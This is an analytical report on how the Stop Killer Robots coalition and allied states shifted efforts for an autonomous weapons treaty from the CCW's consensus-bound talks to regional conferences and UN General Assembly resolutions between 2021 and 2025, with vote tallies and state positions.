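# Stop Killer Robots and the move from the CCW to the UN General Assembly

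## Why did the coalition look for a forum other than the CCW?

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A drone sent towards an area to find and strike vehicles by itself would fit this definition, but one whose remote operator picks each target does not. Diplomats usually call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while campaigners usually call them "killer robots". Since 2014, states have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines.

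Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons. It began in October 2012, when Human Rights Watch invited a dozen activists from a handful of groups to discuss military spending on artificial intelligence. Wareham recalls in *Passing the Baton* that media pundits immediately derided the name and called the goal futile. Ten years later, the coalition counted 190 member organisations in 67 countries (Stop Killer Robots, 2022), and its *About Us* page now puts the number above 300.

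Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was the coalition's first coordinator, until March 2021. Article 36, a small British organisation that works on weapons law, then took over coordinating the staff. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* (2024) and the following year's report list its co-founder Richard Moyes as campaign coordinator. Nicole van Rooijen, who came from the International Committee of the Red Cross, has been executive director since January 2025, and Elizabeth Minor, previously an adviser at Article 36, has been head of policy since August 2025. A steering committee of member organisations oversees the staff. Some of the coalition's most influential texts come from Bonnie Docherty, who works for Human Rights Watch and teaches at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. She was the lead author of Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which argues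 in detail for negotiating somewhere other than the CCW.

The founders wanted a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The coalition now wants states to prohibit systems that operate without meaningful human control, prohibit systems that target people, and regulate all other systems so that a person keeps control of them. Diplomats call this mix of bans and rules a two-tier approach. "Meaningful human control" is the coalition's own standard, and Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) divides it into decision-making, technological and operational components. These cover, roughly, what the person knows and decides, how predictably the machine behaves, and where and for how long it may operate. In a companion briefing, Docherty (2020) offered the proposal as a starting point and left the wording to negotiators.

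### How consensus becomes a veto

For years the coalition asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons in the form of a new CCW protocol. The parties to the CCW gave the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, in which states discuss proposals and draft reports. Only the parties, not the group, can decide to start negotiations. They can do so at their annual meeting or at a Review Conference, which they normally hold every five years (the latest was in November 2026).

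The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, which a 2005 United Nations legal opinion, quoted by Human Rights Watch, defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A single state can therefore block a decision by objecting, however many others are in favour. Every party formally has this power, but Human Rights Watch argues that a major military power can use it without much hesitation, while a small state that does so may alienate an ally it needs.

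A single state can block procedural decisions as well as substantive ones. When the expert group met for five days in March 2022, Russia refused to adopt the agenda because its representatives could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of the sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine. The group spent two days on that dispute and the other three in closed informal sessions. In July, most states backed a German proposal to meet for 20 days in 2023, but Russia and a few others dissented, and the group did not decide whether it would meet for 20 days or 10. Such objections do not always succeed. When Russia and India tried at the July meeting to stop a non-governmental organisation from commenting on the draft report, other states objected and the chair let it continue. But in November 2022, after another meeting ended with no commitment to negotiate, Stop Killer Robots described the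 CCW as deadlocked.

The CCW's limited membership is another difficulty. The convention had 126 parties in 2022, two of which, the Holy See and the State of Palestine, are not members of the United Nations. Close to seventy of the 193 UN members, including Egypt, Indonesia and Iran, were therefore outside the convention and had no part in its decisions.

### The Review Conference of December 2021

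The coalition's leaders had doubts about the CCW well before the Sixth Review Conference opened in Geneva on 13 December 2021. In her last message as coordinator, printed in Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022), Wareham wrote that the CCW "looks unlikely to deliver a credible outcome". Two weeks before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) described the choice as either agreeing a mandate to negotiate a protocol or leaving the CCW to negotiate elsewhere. As the conference began, Article 36's *CCW Review Conference will provide a foundation for negotiations*, whose title continues "regardless of outcome", also urged states to use the week to build a collective voice for a treaty.

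The expert group had met just before the conference and could not agree on any recommendation about a mandate, so the conference had to decide. Austria called for urgent negotiations on prohibitions. South Africa proposed moving to "concrete negotiations", and the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of more than 100 mostly developing countries, asked for a legally binding instrument. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch. Because decisions required consensus, their opposition was enough to block it. The parties gave the expert group ten more days of meetings in 2022 and told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", without mentioning negotiations.

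Among the opponents, the United States favoured non-binding principles and good practices, while Russia, according to Human Rights Watch, opposed new rules of any kind. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, instead describes both as advocates of a looser "code of conduct". The US position left room for the CCW to produce a voluntary text, but Russia's did not if Human Rights Watch is right.

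These states blocked a majority, but its size depends on how supporters are counted. *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, Stop Killer Robots' statement at the close of the conference, counts 68 states calling for a legal instrument. If all of them were parties to the CCW, that is only a little over half of the membership. Human Rights Watch speaks of a "vast majority", which one can reach by adding the members of the Non-Aligned Movement on the basis of their group statement. The smaller majority is a weaker base for a treaty.

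Both states and campaigners were frustrated. On the last day, Switzerland and 15 other states said that "the consensus practice of this forum" should not "be abused." Steve Goose, then arms director at Human Rights Watch, called the result "a wholly inadequate response" to the concerns about killer robots. Isabelle Jones, the coalition's outreach manager, wrote on its behalf that a minority including the United States and Russia was using consensus to hold the majority hostage, and that an "external process" now looked like the only way to make substantive progress.

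### Two other ways to make a treaty

An external process could take more than one form. In *An Agenda for Action*, Docherty and her students compared three treaties that states had negotiated after a consensus-based forum failed them. Individual governments organised stand-alone processes outside the United Nations for two of the treaties, and the General Assembly convened a conference for the third.

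The landmine treaty is the model for the stand-alone route. A CCW Review Conference in the mid-1990s had only amended a protocol, which fell well short of a ban. In October 1996, 75 states that favoured a ban met in Ottawa, and at the end Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to come back by the end of 1997 and sign one. Canada and a core group of states, including Austria, Norway and South Africa, ran the conferences that followed. To take full part in the final negotiations in Oslo, a state had to sign a declaration committing it to conclude a treaty that year. Governments that would not sign could watch as observers, alongside UN agencies, the Red Cross and the campaigners. The rules allowed the conference to change the draft by a two-thirds majority, but it never needed such a vote. In December 1997, 121 states signed the treaty.

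Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area. In 2006 several states blocked a proposal to negotiate on them at another CCW Review Conference, and Norway announced on the last day that it would start its own process. States again had to endorse a declaration, this time one drawn up in Wellington, before they could negotiate at the final conference in Dublin. There was again a two-thirds rule, and the president could put the whole treaty to a vote if talks stalled. No vote was needed, and 107 states adopted the text by acclamation in May 2008, fifteen months after the first meeting. The situation in December 2021 was similar, except that no government offered on the last day to host a separate process.

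The General Assembly convened the talks on a nuclear weapons ban. In 2015 it set up a working group, which recommended a legally binding instrument, and in 2016 it voted to hold a negotiating conference in New York. States could take part without first signing a declaration, because the resolution already stated the purpose of the talks. The nuclear-armed states still stayed away. Campaigners could speak in the open plenary sessions, but delegates finished the text in closed meetings that excluded campaigners and the Red Cross. Human Rights Watch considers this exclusion a serious drawback of the General Assembly route. The conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by vote in July 2017, with the Netherlands voting against and one state abstaining. Under a consensus rule, the Dutch objection would have blocked the treaty.

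Several governments that supported a treaty had told Human Rights Watch privately that opening a second track might look like bad faith towards the CCW, which had received three new proposals as recently as March 2022. In 2019 the CCW parties had agreed that the convention offers "an appropriate framework", and Human Rights Watch reads "an" as leaving room for others. It adds that a second process would not prevent work under the CCW from continuing. It has stronger evidence against the worry that a treaty made outside the United Nations would lack legitimacy. The landmine treaty, which was negotiated outside the UN, had 164 parties in 2022, compared with the CCW's 126.

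A harder objection is that all the major military powers can take part in the CCW, but they might not join a treaty negotiated elsewhere, and it would not bind them if they stayed out. Human Rights Watch replies that more than half of the countries with stocks of cluster munitions took part in the Norwegian process, and that a strong treaty stigmatises a weapon even among states that do not join. The claim about stigma is much harder to check than the one about participation, and China, Russia and the United States have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the one on cluster munitions. The model may suit autonomous weapons less well, because in 2022 a small number of powerful states were doing much of the development and some of them were objecting in Geneva. A treaty without them would at first have restrained mainly countries that had no such weapons. Human Rights Watch's argument still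 holds if the realistic alternative was no treaty at all, and by late 2022 the CCW talks had given little reason to expect one.

### What a General Assembly vote can do

No single state can block a resolution in the General Assembly, where each member state has one vote and none has a veto. A draft resolution on weapons goes first to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, in which every member state sits. If the committee approves the draft, the same states vote on it again in the full Assembly. The first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, took this path in late 2023, beginning with the committee vote described in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

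However, Assembly resolutions on weapons do not oblige states to give anything up. Some express concern, request a report from the Secretary-General or put the subject on next year's agenda, and a government can support all of that without changing its own plans. Negotiations begin only if the Assembly decides to hold them. The 2016 nuclear resolution, which convened a "conference to negotiate a legally binding instrument", received 123 votes. The previous year's resolution, which only created the working group, had received 138. This small drop suggests that a large majority for discussing a weapon can shrink when states vote on whether to negotiate a treaty.

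### The joint statement of October 2022

The coalition's allies had made a first attempt in New York shortly before *An Agenda for Action* appeared. On 21 October 2022, Austria read the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) to the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. The committee did not vote on the statement, which gave no instructions, but its signatories were notable. They included long-standing supporters of a treaty, such as Costa Rica, Mexico and the Philippines, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, which had opposed a protocol ten months earlier. France, Germany, Japan and South Korea also signed, but China, India, Israel and Russia did not.

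The 70 signatories praised the "important work" done in the CCW and endorsed its 2019 guiding principles, but conceded that it had been "difficult to translate progress made in the CCW's discussions into further concrete outcomes". They asked the Secretary-General to press states for an outcome in the expert group, which suggests they were not about to abandon the forum. They also urged the parties to the CCW, "together with all UN Member States", to intensify their consideration of the issue, thereby including countries outside the convention.

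The signatories' positions fell well short of the coalition's demands. They favoured prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and regulating others, but did not mention a ban on systems that target people. They wrote of "appropriate control, judgement and involvement" rather than the coalition's "meaningful human control", and admitted that states understand such terms differently. They also called for "internationally agreed rules and limits", which could mean a treaty or a voluntary declaration.

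Moyes (2022), in *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons*, openly acknowledged that the text was vague. Austria had drafted it for broad appeal, he wrote, and had left open whether the outcome must be a legal instrument and whether the CCW was the only way forward. Moyes himself thought the CCW was not the only way. It mattered more to him that NATO members which had so far avoided the idea of a treaty were willing to join a statement with governments that demanded one, something the fixed groups in Geneva had discouraged. That is a reasonable reading of the list of signatories, though the United States could sign such a text without changing its position on a binding treaty.

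Moyes expected no meaningful formal result from the CCW, but he did not advise states to abandon it. In the same piece for Article 36, he proposed that they use the 2023 sessions in Geneva to refine what a treaty should contain, and build support at meetings elsewhere, starting with Costa Rica's in February 2023, which produced the Belén Communiqué. He proposed that they choose between a free-standing process and a United Nations mandate by the end of that year.

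## What did the conferences in Costa Rica and Vienna add?

### Costa Rica, February 2023

The Costa Rican meeting, where Moyes wanted states to start building support, was the first regional conference of governments on autonomous weapons. It took place on 23 and 24 February 2023 in Belén, a town outside San José after which the final text was named. Costa Rica's government organised it with a local non-governmental organisation, the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM). *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, an event notice posted by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, describes the government as the host and FUNPADEM as its partner. The government's involvement was necessary because a foundation could not ask neighbouring states for a common position.

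Nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean sent officials to the Costa Rica conference, as Docherty and Wareham report in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. Another 13 states came as observers, including Austria, Germany and Japan. Russia and the United States, which had opposed a binding protocol in Geneva, were observers too. They heard the case for a treaty, but only the region's states issued the final statement.

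The exact number of states that adopted that text is unclear. The coalition gives 33, the number of UN members in the region, while Human Rights Watch says "more than 30". The coalition's New Zealand campaigners also give 33 in Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023), but they list only 29 states from the region as taking part, leaving out Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua and Saint Kitts and Nevis. These four may have joined the text without sending a delegation. On any of these counts, almost the whole region supported it.

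The coalition held its own global meeting in San José in the three days before the conference. The 68 campaigners who came discussed "digital dehumanisation", the coalition's term for reducing people to data points that are then used to make decisions about them. Costa Rica's vice-minister for multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, told the closing session that his government wanted to move forward "right now", according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023).

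Kantack, a Harvard law student who was there, writes that Costa Rica made sure non-governmental organisations could make statements and sit on panels at its conference. Three months earlier in Geneva, Russia had insisted on removing campaigners from an informal CCW session and eventually got its way. Docherty spoke in Costa Rica, and her remarks, *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), concentrated on systems that target people and systems that apply force without meaningful human control. She also told the governments about Human Rights Watch's research on other forums where they could negotiate.

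### What the Belén Communiqué committed states to do

In the Belén Communiqué, the states agreed to work together for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding international instrument that would contain both bans and rules on autonomy in weapons systems. The instrument was meant to ensure compliance with international law and ethical standards, and to prevent social and humanitarian harm. According to The Costa Rica News, the states also agreed to actively advance common positions for the negotiations, to cooperate more closely with international organisations, campaigners and academics, and to keep talking among themselves to develop recommendations they could promote in the CCW and other multilateral forums.

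This went well beyond the 70-state joint statement of October 2022, which had not insisted on a binding instrument. The communiqué also adopts the coalition's standard, with the words "paramount to maintain meaningful human control". Agreeing on such language was easier in a region where many governments already wanted a treaty, and without the United States and its allies among the signatories.

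The coalition did not get everything it wanted. The commitment to negotiate mentions prohibitions but does not say which systems they would cover. *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023), by UNA-UK, a British group that works with the coalition, interprets the wording as suggesting that the 33 states would like to ban certain systems outright, "such as those that target humans". That may be right, but a government could sign the communiqué and later propose a much narrower ban. The communiqué is also a political statement, not a treaty, so a signatory could abandon the commitment without breaking any law.

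The Belén Communiqué competed with two other texts presented on 16 February, a week before the Costa Rica conference. The United States proposed a political declaration of non-binding good practices for military AI, and the Netherlands issued a "call to action" on responsible military AI at the end of a conference in The Hague that it had hosted with South Korea. By the Dutch count, 57 countries endorsed the call to action, more than supported the communiqué. Unlike the communiqué, neither text called for new law, and the coalition dismissed both as "vague and incoherent visions".

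### How the coalition read the result

The coalition praised the communiqué for "genuine political leadership in showing a way forward". In *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), Moyes's organisation, Article 36, welcomed a text that "normalises political work on the issue outside the CCW", gives other regions a model and brings in Caribbean states with no seat in that forum. Article 36 acknowledged that the communiqué set no "specific roadmap". It expected no breakthrough in Geneva that March, but thought the CCW's stagnation would now look worse beside real political action elsewhere.

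Less than two weeks after the meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross told the CCW's expert group that the signatories included states not yet party to the convention (ICRC, 2023). The meeting would make work outside the CCW normal only if other governments followed, and several soon did.

The states mentioned the CCW alongside other forums and left open where a treaty should be negotiated. Amnesty International, a member of the coalition, welcomed "the decision to work in alternative forums" in *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023), but the states had not really taken such a decision. According to Just Security, Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago spoke favourably of action in the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council, but that was their own view and not the region's.

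The communiqué did not win over the states that had been blocking negotiations. Stop Killer Robots reported that at the March session in Geneva, Russia, India and Israel warned that they would not move to negotiate a legal instrument. The campaign otherwise described the mood as positive, and no state disrupted the substantive discussions.

### The regional texts of 2023 and 2024

Other groups of states took up the call within weeks. At the Ibero-American summit in March 2023, the leaders of 22 countries, including Spain, Portugal and Andorra, adopted a special communiqué asking for negotiations on a binding instrument. *The story so far*, Stop Killer Robots' timeline, then lists a similar statement by seven members of the Central American Integration System. The General Assembly of the Organization of American States (OAS) and the Central American Parliament also passed resolutions on the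 subject that year, according to a speech by the ICRC's director for the Americas. The coalition had addressed the OAS Permanent Council, and TEDIC's *Re(x)sisting digital dehumanization* describes how a member group from Paraguay took an exhibition to events around an OAS assembly to press governments. In Port of Spain on 6 September 2023, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a declaration that 15 states endorsed, as Human Rights Watch (2023) notes. At the first African meeting on the subject, held in Freetown in April 2024, the members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) called for "new legally binding rules, with prohibitions and regulations" in the Freetown Communiqué.

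The Caribbean declaration came closest to what the coalition wanted. It commits states to work towards an instrument that includes both of the coalition's proposed bans, one of which covers systems that target people, and rules for all other systems. This may be partly because the coalition was a partner in organising the conference, as Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* mentions. The Caribbean governments also added their own concern that such weapons could be diverted to criminals and terrorist groups.

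Some of this support overlaps. Costa Rica, for example, belongs to the groups behind the Belén, Ibero-American and Central American texts, so adding up the signatures would count it three times. The Freetown meeting did more to broaden support geographically, because it took the call for a binding instrument to a region that had not yet made such a call.

### Vienna, April 2024

The Austrian foreign ministry held its conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", in Vienna's Hofburg palace on 29 and 30 April 2024, and did not limit it to one region. By then the General Assembly had adopted resolution 78/241, which requested a report from the UN Secretary-General, and he was collecting governments' views for it. *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* (2024), by Stop Killer Robots, counts 144 states and over 1,000 participants, including 60 Stop Killer Robots campaigners,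 and calls the conference the biggest gathering on the subject so far outside the UN. Breezy Scroll, a news site that drew on the agency AFP, gives 143 countries.

The coalition began its work in Vienna on 28 April, the day before the conference, with a civil society forum called "Action at the Crossroads". It held the forum with the Austrian Red Cross and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and the Austrian foreign ministry helped organise it. According to Article 36's *Vienna Conference*, the forum included panels, discussions and art, and speakers pressed for treaty negotiations to begin urgently. Campaigners then spoke at the conference itself, including Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, who addressed the delegates on the second day.

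The Vienna conference drew more prominent speakers than an expert meeting in Geneva usually attracts. They included the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the UN's disarmament chief and the foreign ministers of Austria, Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Pope Francis sent a message. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) also lists a keynote by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Austrian minister, Alexander Schallenberg, opened the conference by calling the present "the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation", after the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bombs. He wanted rules that would at least ensure that people decide who lives and who dies.

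Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, reports near-universal agreement at the conference that using autonomous weapons in battle without persistent human control is inconsistent with international law and morality. Delegates disagreed about what to do next. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from technology, called the CCW process "a dead end" because of the consensus rule. He wanted the General Assembly to negotiate a treaty instead.

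Most of the states represented shared Aguirre's view, according to Klare, who names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, New Zealand, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa and Switzerland. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States indicated that the CCW was still the most appropriate place for further discussion. The first group is probably less united than Klare's list suggests, because he describes its members as supporting negotiations on a treaty, and a state can want a treaty without having given up on the CCW. He writes only that most participants "appeared" to favour leaving the CCW, a judgement he based on public statements because there was no vote.

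### The chair's summary

Austria, as chair, issued a summary at the end of the conference. Schallenberg found a "strong convergence" on a two-tier approach, with explicit prohibitions on systems that cannot be used in line with international law or that are ethically unacceptable. The summary also calls the targeting of people "a most pressing ethical issue", which comes close to the coalition's demand for a ban on systems that target people but does not adopt it. Klare writes that, according to the organisers, the conference reached no conclusion on exactly how to regulate.

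A chair's summary binds no one because it is the chair's own account of a discussion. Delegations do not vote on it or sign it. The wording can obscure this. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that in a final statement "the group" had affirmed "our strong commitment" to work for an international legal instrument. A reader could easily conclude that more than 140 countries had promised to pursue a treaty. The coalition's headline, that the conference "affirms commitment to new international law", leaves much the same impression. Because attending did not count as agreement, governments that shared Austria's conclusions had to say so themselves.

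The Secretary-General's request for views gave them one way to do it. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024) reproduces in its annexes the replies that arrived by 25 May, less than four weeks after the Vienna conference. Several states mentioned that conference in their replies or welcomed the regional ones. The first reply is a joint one from 22 Latin American and European countries, including Spain, Portugal and Andorra. They appear to be the same 22 that had adopted the Ibero-American communiqué, so at least that group was still acting jointly a year later.

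The report also records that "many" states supported the two-tier approach, but in a narrower form than in Schallenberg's summary. The report describes a prohibition on systems that cannot be used in accordance with international law, and does not mention a separate category of ethically unacceptable systems. The difference matters to the coalition because its case against systems that target people is largely ethical. The Vienna conference did not produce this convergence alone. Several states credited the CCW's expert group with progress and cited agreement around the two tiers as one of its main results.

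### How much support did the meetings show?

Attendance at the Vienna conference does not prove that states supported binding rules, though the coalition said in a statement afterwards that the "widespread participation clearly demonstrates the growing consensus" for them. The United States and the United Kingdom attended, and both preferred voluntary constraints. Governments also go to conferences to hear what others are planning, or to argue against it. The turnout does show that well over a hundred governments thought the subject important enough to send representatives, including some, such as Egypt, that had no part in the CCW's decisions.

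The number of states that have publicly called for a treaty is a better measure. Kantack put it at 86 around the time of the Costa Rican conference, and Human Rights Watch put it at 100 by October 2023. Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted more than 120 in a statement delivered at the UN in New York in May 2025. Campaigners made all three counts and may not have applied the same test each time. Still, the rise fits with what the regional meetings were designed to do, since a single declaration can put a whole group of small states on record. It is harder to say how many of these governments would have supported a treaty if someone had simply asked them.

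None of these texts bound the countries most likely to build the weapons. In their replies to the Secretary-General, several governments warned that parallel processes outside the expert group could be counterproductive and lead to fragmentation. Others saw advantages in including more countries, especially if the other discussions supported the group's work.

In its 2025 statement, the coalition claimed less for the conferences than it had after Vienna. It thanked their hosts for building political momentum and said they had "helped move this issue beyond the CCW talks in Geneva". The record supports this claim, although the Geneva talks continued throughout. Schallenberg and his allies planned to take the convergence they had found in Vienna to the General Assembly in September 2024.

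## What did the General Assembly resolutions do?

In the autumn of 2023, before it hosted the Vienna conference, Austria led a group of states in proposing the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The First Committee approved another in each of the next three years. The first three resolutions share the title "Lethal autonomous weapons systems", and none of them started treaty negotiations. The Assembly attached a different practical step to each.

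### 2023: a report and a place on the agenda

On 5 October 2023, a few weeks before the first vote, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, head of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly urged world leaders to negotiate a binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions, and to finish by 2026. Computer Weekly (2023) quotes their argument that "setting clear international red lines will benefit all States".

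The resolution's sponsors asked for much less. In resolution 78/241 of 22 December 2023, the Assembly told Guterres to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons, including on the part people should play in using force, and to report on them at its next session, with the replies annexed. It also told him to invite views from international organisations, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry, and put the subject on its provisional agenda for 2024.

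In the rest of the United Nations text, the Assembly expressed concern or approval but did not call for a treaty, a ban or negotiations. It welcomed the "ongoing and valuable work" of the CCW's expert group and wanted states to address the problem "in particular through" that group. In one sentence, it acknowledged both the Costa Rican and Caribbean conferences, which had called for new law, and the Dutch summit, which had not.

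The agenda item probably mattered most in the long run. States had debated the 2023 draft under the general heading of disarmament, and a separate item gave them a regular occasion to make further proposals. Stop Killer Robots called this part of the text critical and took the resolution as proof that states saw a need for action. The vote also gave a say to countries that had no part in the CCW's decisions. Egypt, for instance, told the First Committee that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the UN's account of the meeting.

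### What the Secretary-General reported

Guterres's report is dated 1 July 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) counts 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, some of which replied jointly, and another 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups. The report was an unusually broad survey of government opinion, though well over half of the UN's members did not contribute.

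Most of the report summarises the replies without taking sides. The summary covers definitions, then challenges, concerns and potential benefits, then the discussions so far and possible next steps. WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), written for a student simulation of the UN, reproduces the text. The summary is expressly "without prejudice to their individual positions", so replying did not commit a government to accepting the others' views.

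Guterres gave his own opinion only in the conclusions. He warned that time for preventive action was running out and repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 that would follow the two-tier approach. This put the head of the UN close to the coalition's position, but he cannot convene negotiations unless states decide to hold them.

### 2024: two days of talks in New York

In resolution 79/62 of 2 December 2024, the Assembly scheduled two days of informal consultations in New York for 2025. According to Human Rights Watch, the resolution opened the consultations to all UN member and observer states and to international and regional organisations. For the first time, every UN member could take part in UN talks devoted to autonomous weapons, whether or not it had joined the CCW.

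Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) made this its main point, but the coalition regarded the resolution as only a small step. It complained that a few militarised states had cut down the text. The talks that remained in the text are informal, so delegates can exchange views but have no mandate to draft or adopt rules.

The consultations opened on 12 May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists Guterres and Spoljaric among the opening speakers. The chair of the CCW's expert group briefed the delegates on its work, and later sessions covered legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, and the regional conferences. Ethics and security each had their own session, whereas the expert group in Geneva works mainly from international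 humanitarian law.

The coalition counted 96 states at the consultations, about half of the UN's membership and far fewer than the 166 that had voted for the resolution. Russia later told the First Committee that the meeting had "boiled down to a repeat" of well-known positions by a limited number of states, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made record. The attendance gives this complaint some support. But 96 states is a fair turnout for a meeting that could not decide anything, and a government new to the subject could learn from positions that Russia already knew.

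### 2025: "with a view to future negotiations"

The third resolution, 80/57 of 1 December 2025, came closer to the coalition's goal in its wording but included less practical action. The Assembly called on the parties to the CCW to work towards completing the "set of elements for an instrument" that the expert group was developing, "with a view to future negotiations". The phrase does not specify when negotiations would start or whether they would produce a treaty. The Assembly also wanted more states to join the CCW.

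The General Assembly mentions a binding treaty only in the resolution's preamble, where it notes the Secretary-General's call for one without endorsing it. The preamble also states that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which is already the law. The Assembly did not order further consultations in New York and only encouraged states "to conduct further exchanges". Its one firm decision was to put the subject on the agenda again in 2026.

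In Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Isabelle Jones called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect what she described as the majority's clear desire to launch negotiations urgently, and she regretted the lack of new consultations. She saw the resolution as a "modest approach" meant to show support for the expert group's mandate without prejudging the result.

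The sponsors could probably have won a vote on a stronger text. The coalition had counted more than 120 states in favour of a treaty that May, well over half of the Assembly. The 2016 resolution that convened the nuclear ban talks had passed with 123 votes in the First Committee and 113 in the full Assembly. But a narrower majority would have left out many of the governments with advanced armed forces, and the sponsors seem to have preferred a weaker text that more of them could accept.

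### How states voted

All three resolutions passed by very large margins, both in the First Committee and in the full Assembly.

| Resolution | Stage | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 78/241 (2023) | Full Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 79/62 (2024) | First Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 79/62 (2024) | Full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
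| 80/57 (2025) | First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 80/57 (2025) | Full Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The same 193 states can vote at both stages, and the results differ mostly because delegations are sometimes absent, though governments also occasionally change their minds. In 2023, 177 states voted or abstained in the committee and 167 did so in the full Assembly, which met three days before Christmas. In 2024, the total rose from 177 to 184 between the two stages. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a short online post, attributes the five additional votes in favour to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada.

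Lower attendance also explains the apparent fall in support in the committee. Votes in favour dropped from 164 in 2023 to 156 in 2025, but eight fewer states took part, and the numbers against and abstaining were the same in both years.

The totals stayed steady, but some major powers changed their votes. Russia voted against all three resolutions and China abstained each time. India voted against the first, abstained on the second and supported the third. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. In the full Assembly in 2025, Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025).

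India's explanation suggests that the sponsors won its vote with concessions. India (2025) acknowledged their efforts "to accommodate our concerns" and repeated that the CCW was the appropriate forum. The features that disappointed the coalition, such as the text's deference to the expert group, may therefore have helped win the support of India, a large military power that had opposed the first resolution.

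The United States objected mainly to two paragraphs. One calls the expert group's rolling text, a set of draft elements for an instrument, "a significant milestone", and the other contains the phrase about future negotiations. The US delegate argued that this language did not reflect what the CCW parties had agreed. The wording does not fully explain the objection, because the delegate also called the New York consultations "not helpful", although the United States had voted for the resolution that set them up. US policy had changed more widely. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also turned against a separate resolution on military AI that it had supported in 2024, warning of a "global governance regime". The article connects this change with President Trump's aim of winning a technological race.

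States can also ask for separate votes on single paragraphs, which show where support was weaker. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the full Assembly's vote on the paragraph about future negotiations as 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions. That is 26 fewer votes in favour than the whole resolution received, mostly because fewer delegations vote on single paragraphs. A fairer comparison is the 150 to 0 vote on the paragraph that mentions the "serious challenges and concerns" raised by such weapons. By that comparison, the mention of negotiations lost the sponsors about a dozen votes.

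### Do talks in New York undermine the CCW?

Governments on every side of the 2025 vote defended the CCW as the right forum, according to their statements in UN Transcripts. Russia's statement was the most hostile to the Assembly's involvement. Russia argued that moving the discussion elsewhere could undermine the expert group's efforts to find a consensus, and that all the key states already took part in the group. It also opposed keeping the subject on the Assembly's agenda, because debating the group's work there might put pressure on the group. Russia holds that existing law needs no updating for autonomous weapons. The CCW suits that position because Russia can block new rules there, though its warning about the group could still be right.

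China objected more mildly. It told the committee that the priority was to concentrate on the expert group and "avoid any disruption to it", according to UN Transcripts. Unlike Russia, China said it wanted states to negotiate a binding instrument once they had agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. It complained that the sponsors kept leaving out lethality and so widened the subject. Iran raised a similar point about definitions and also preferred the CCW, although it was not a party to the convention in 2022.

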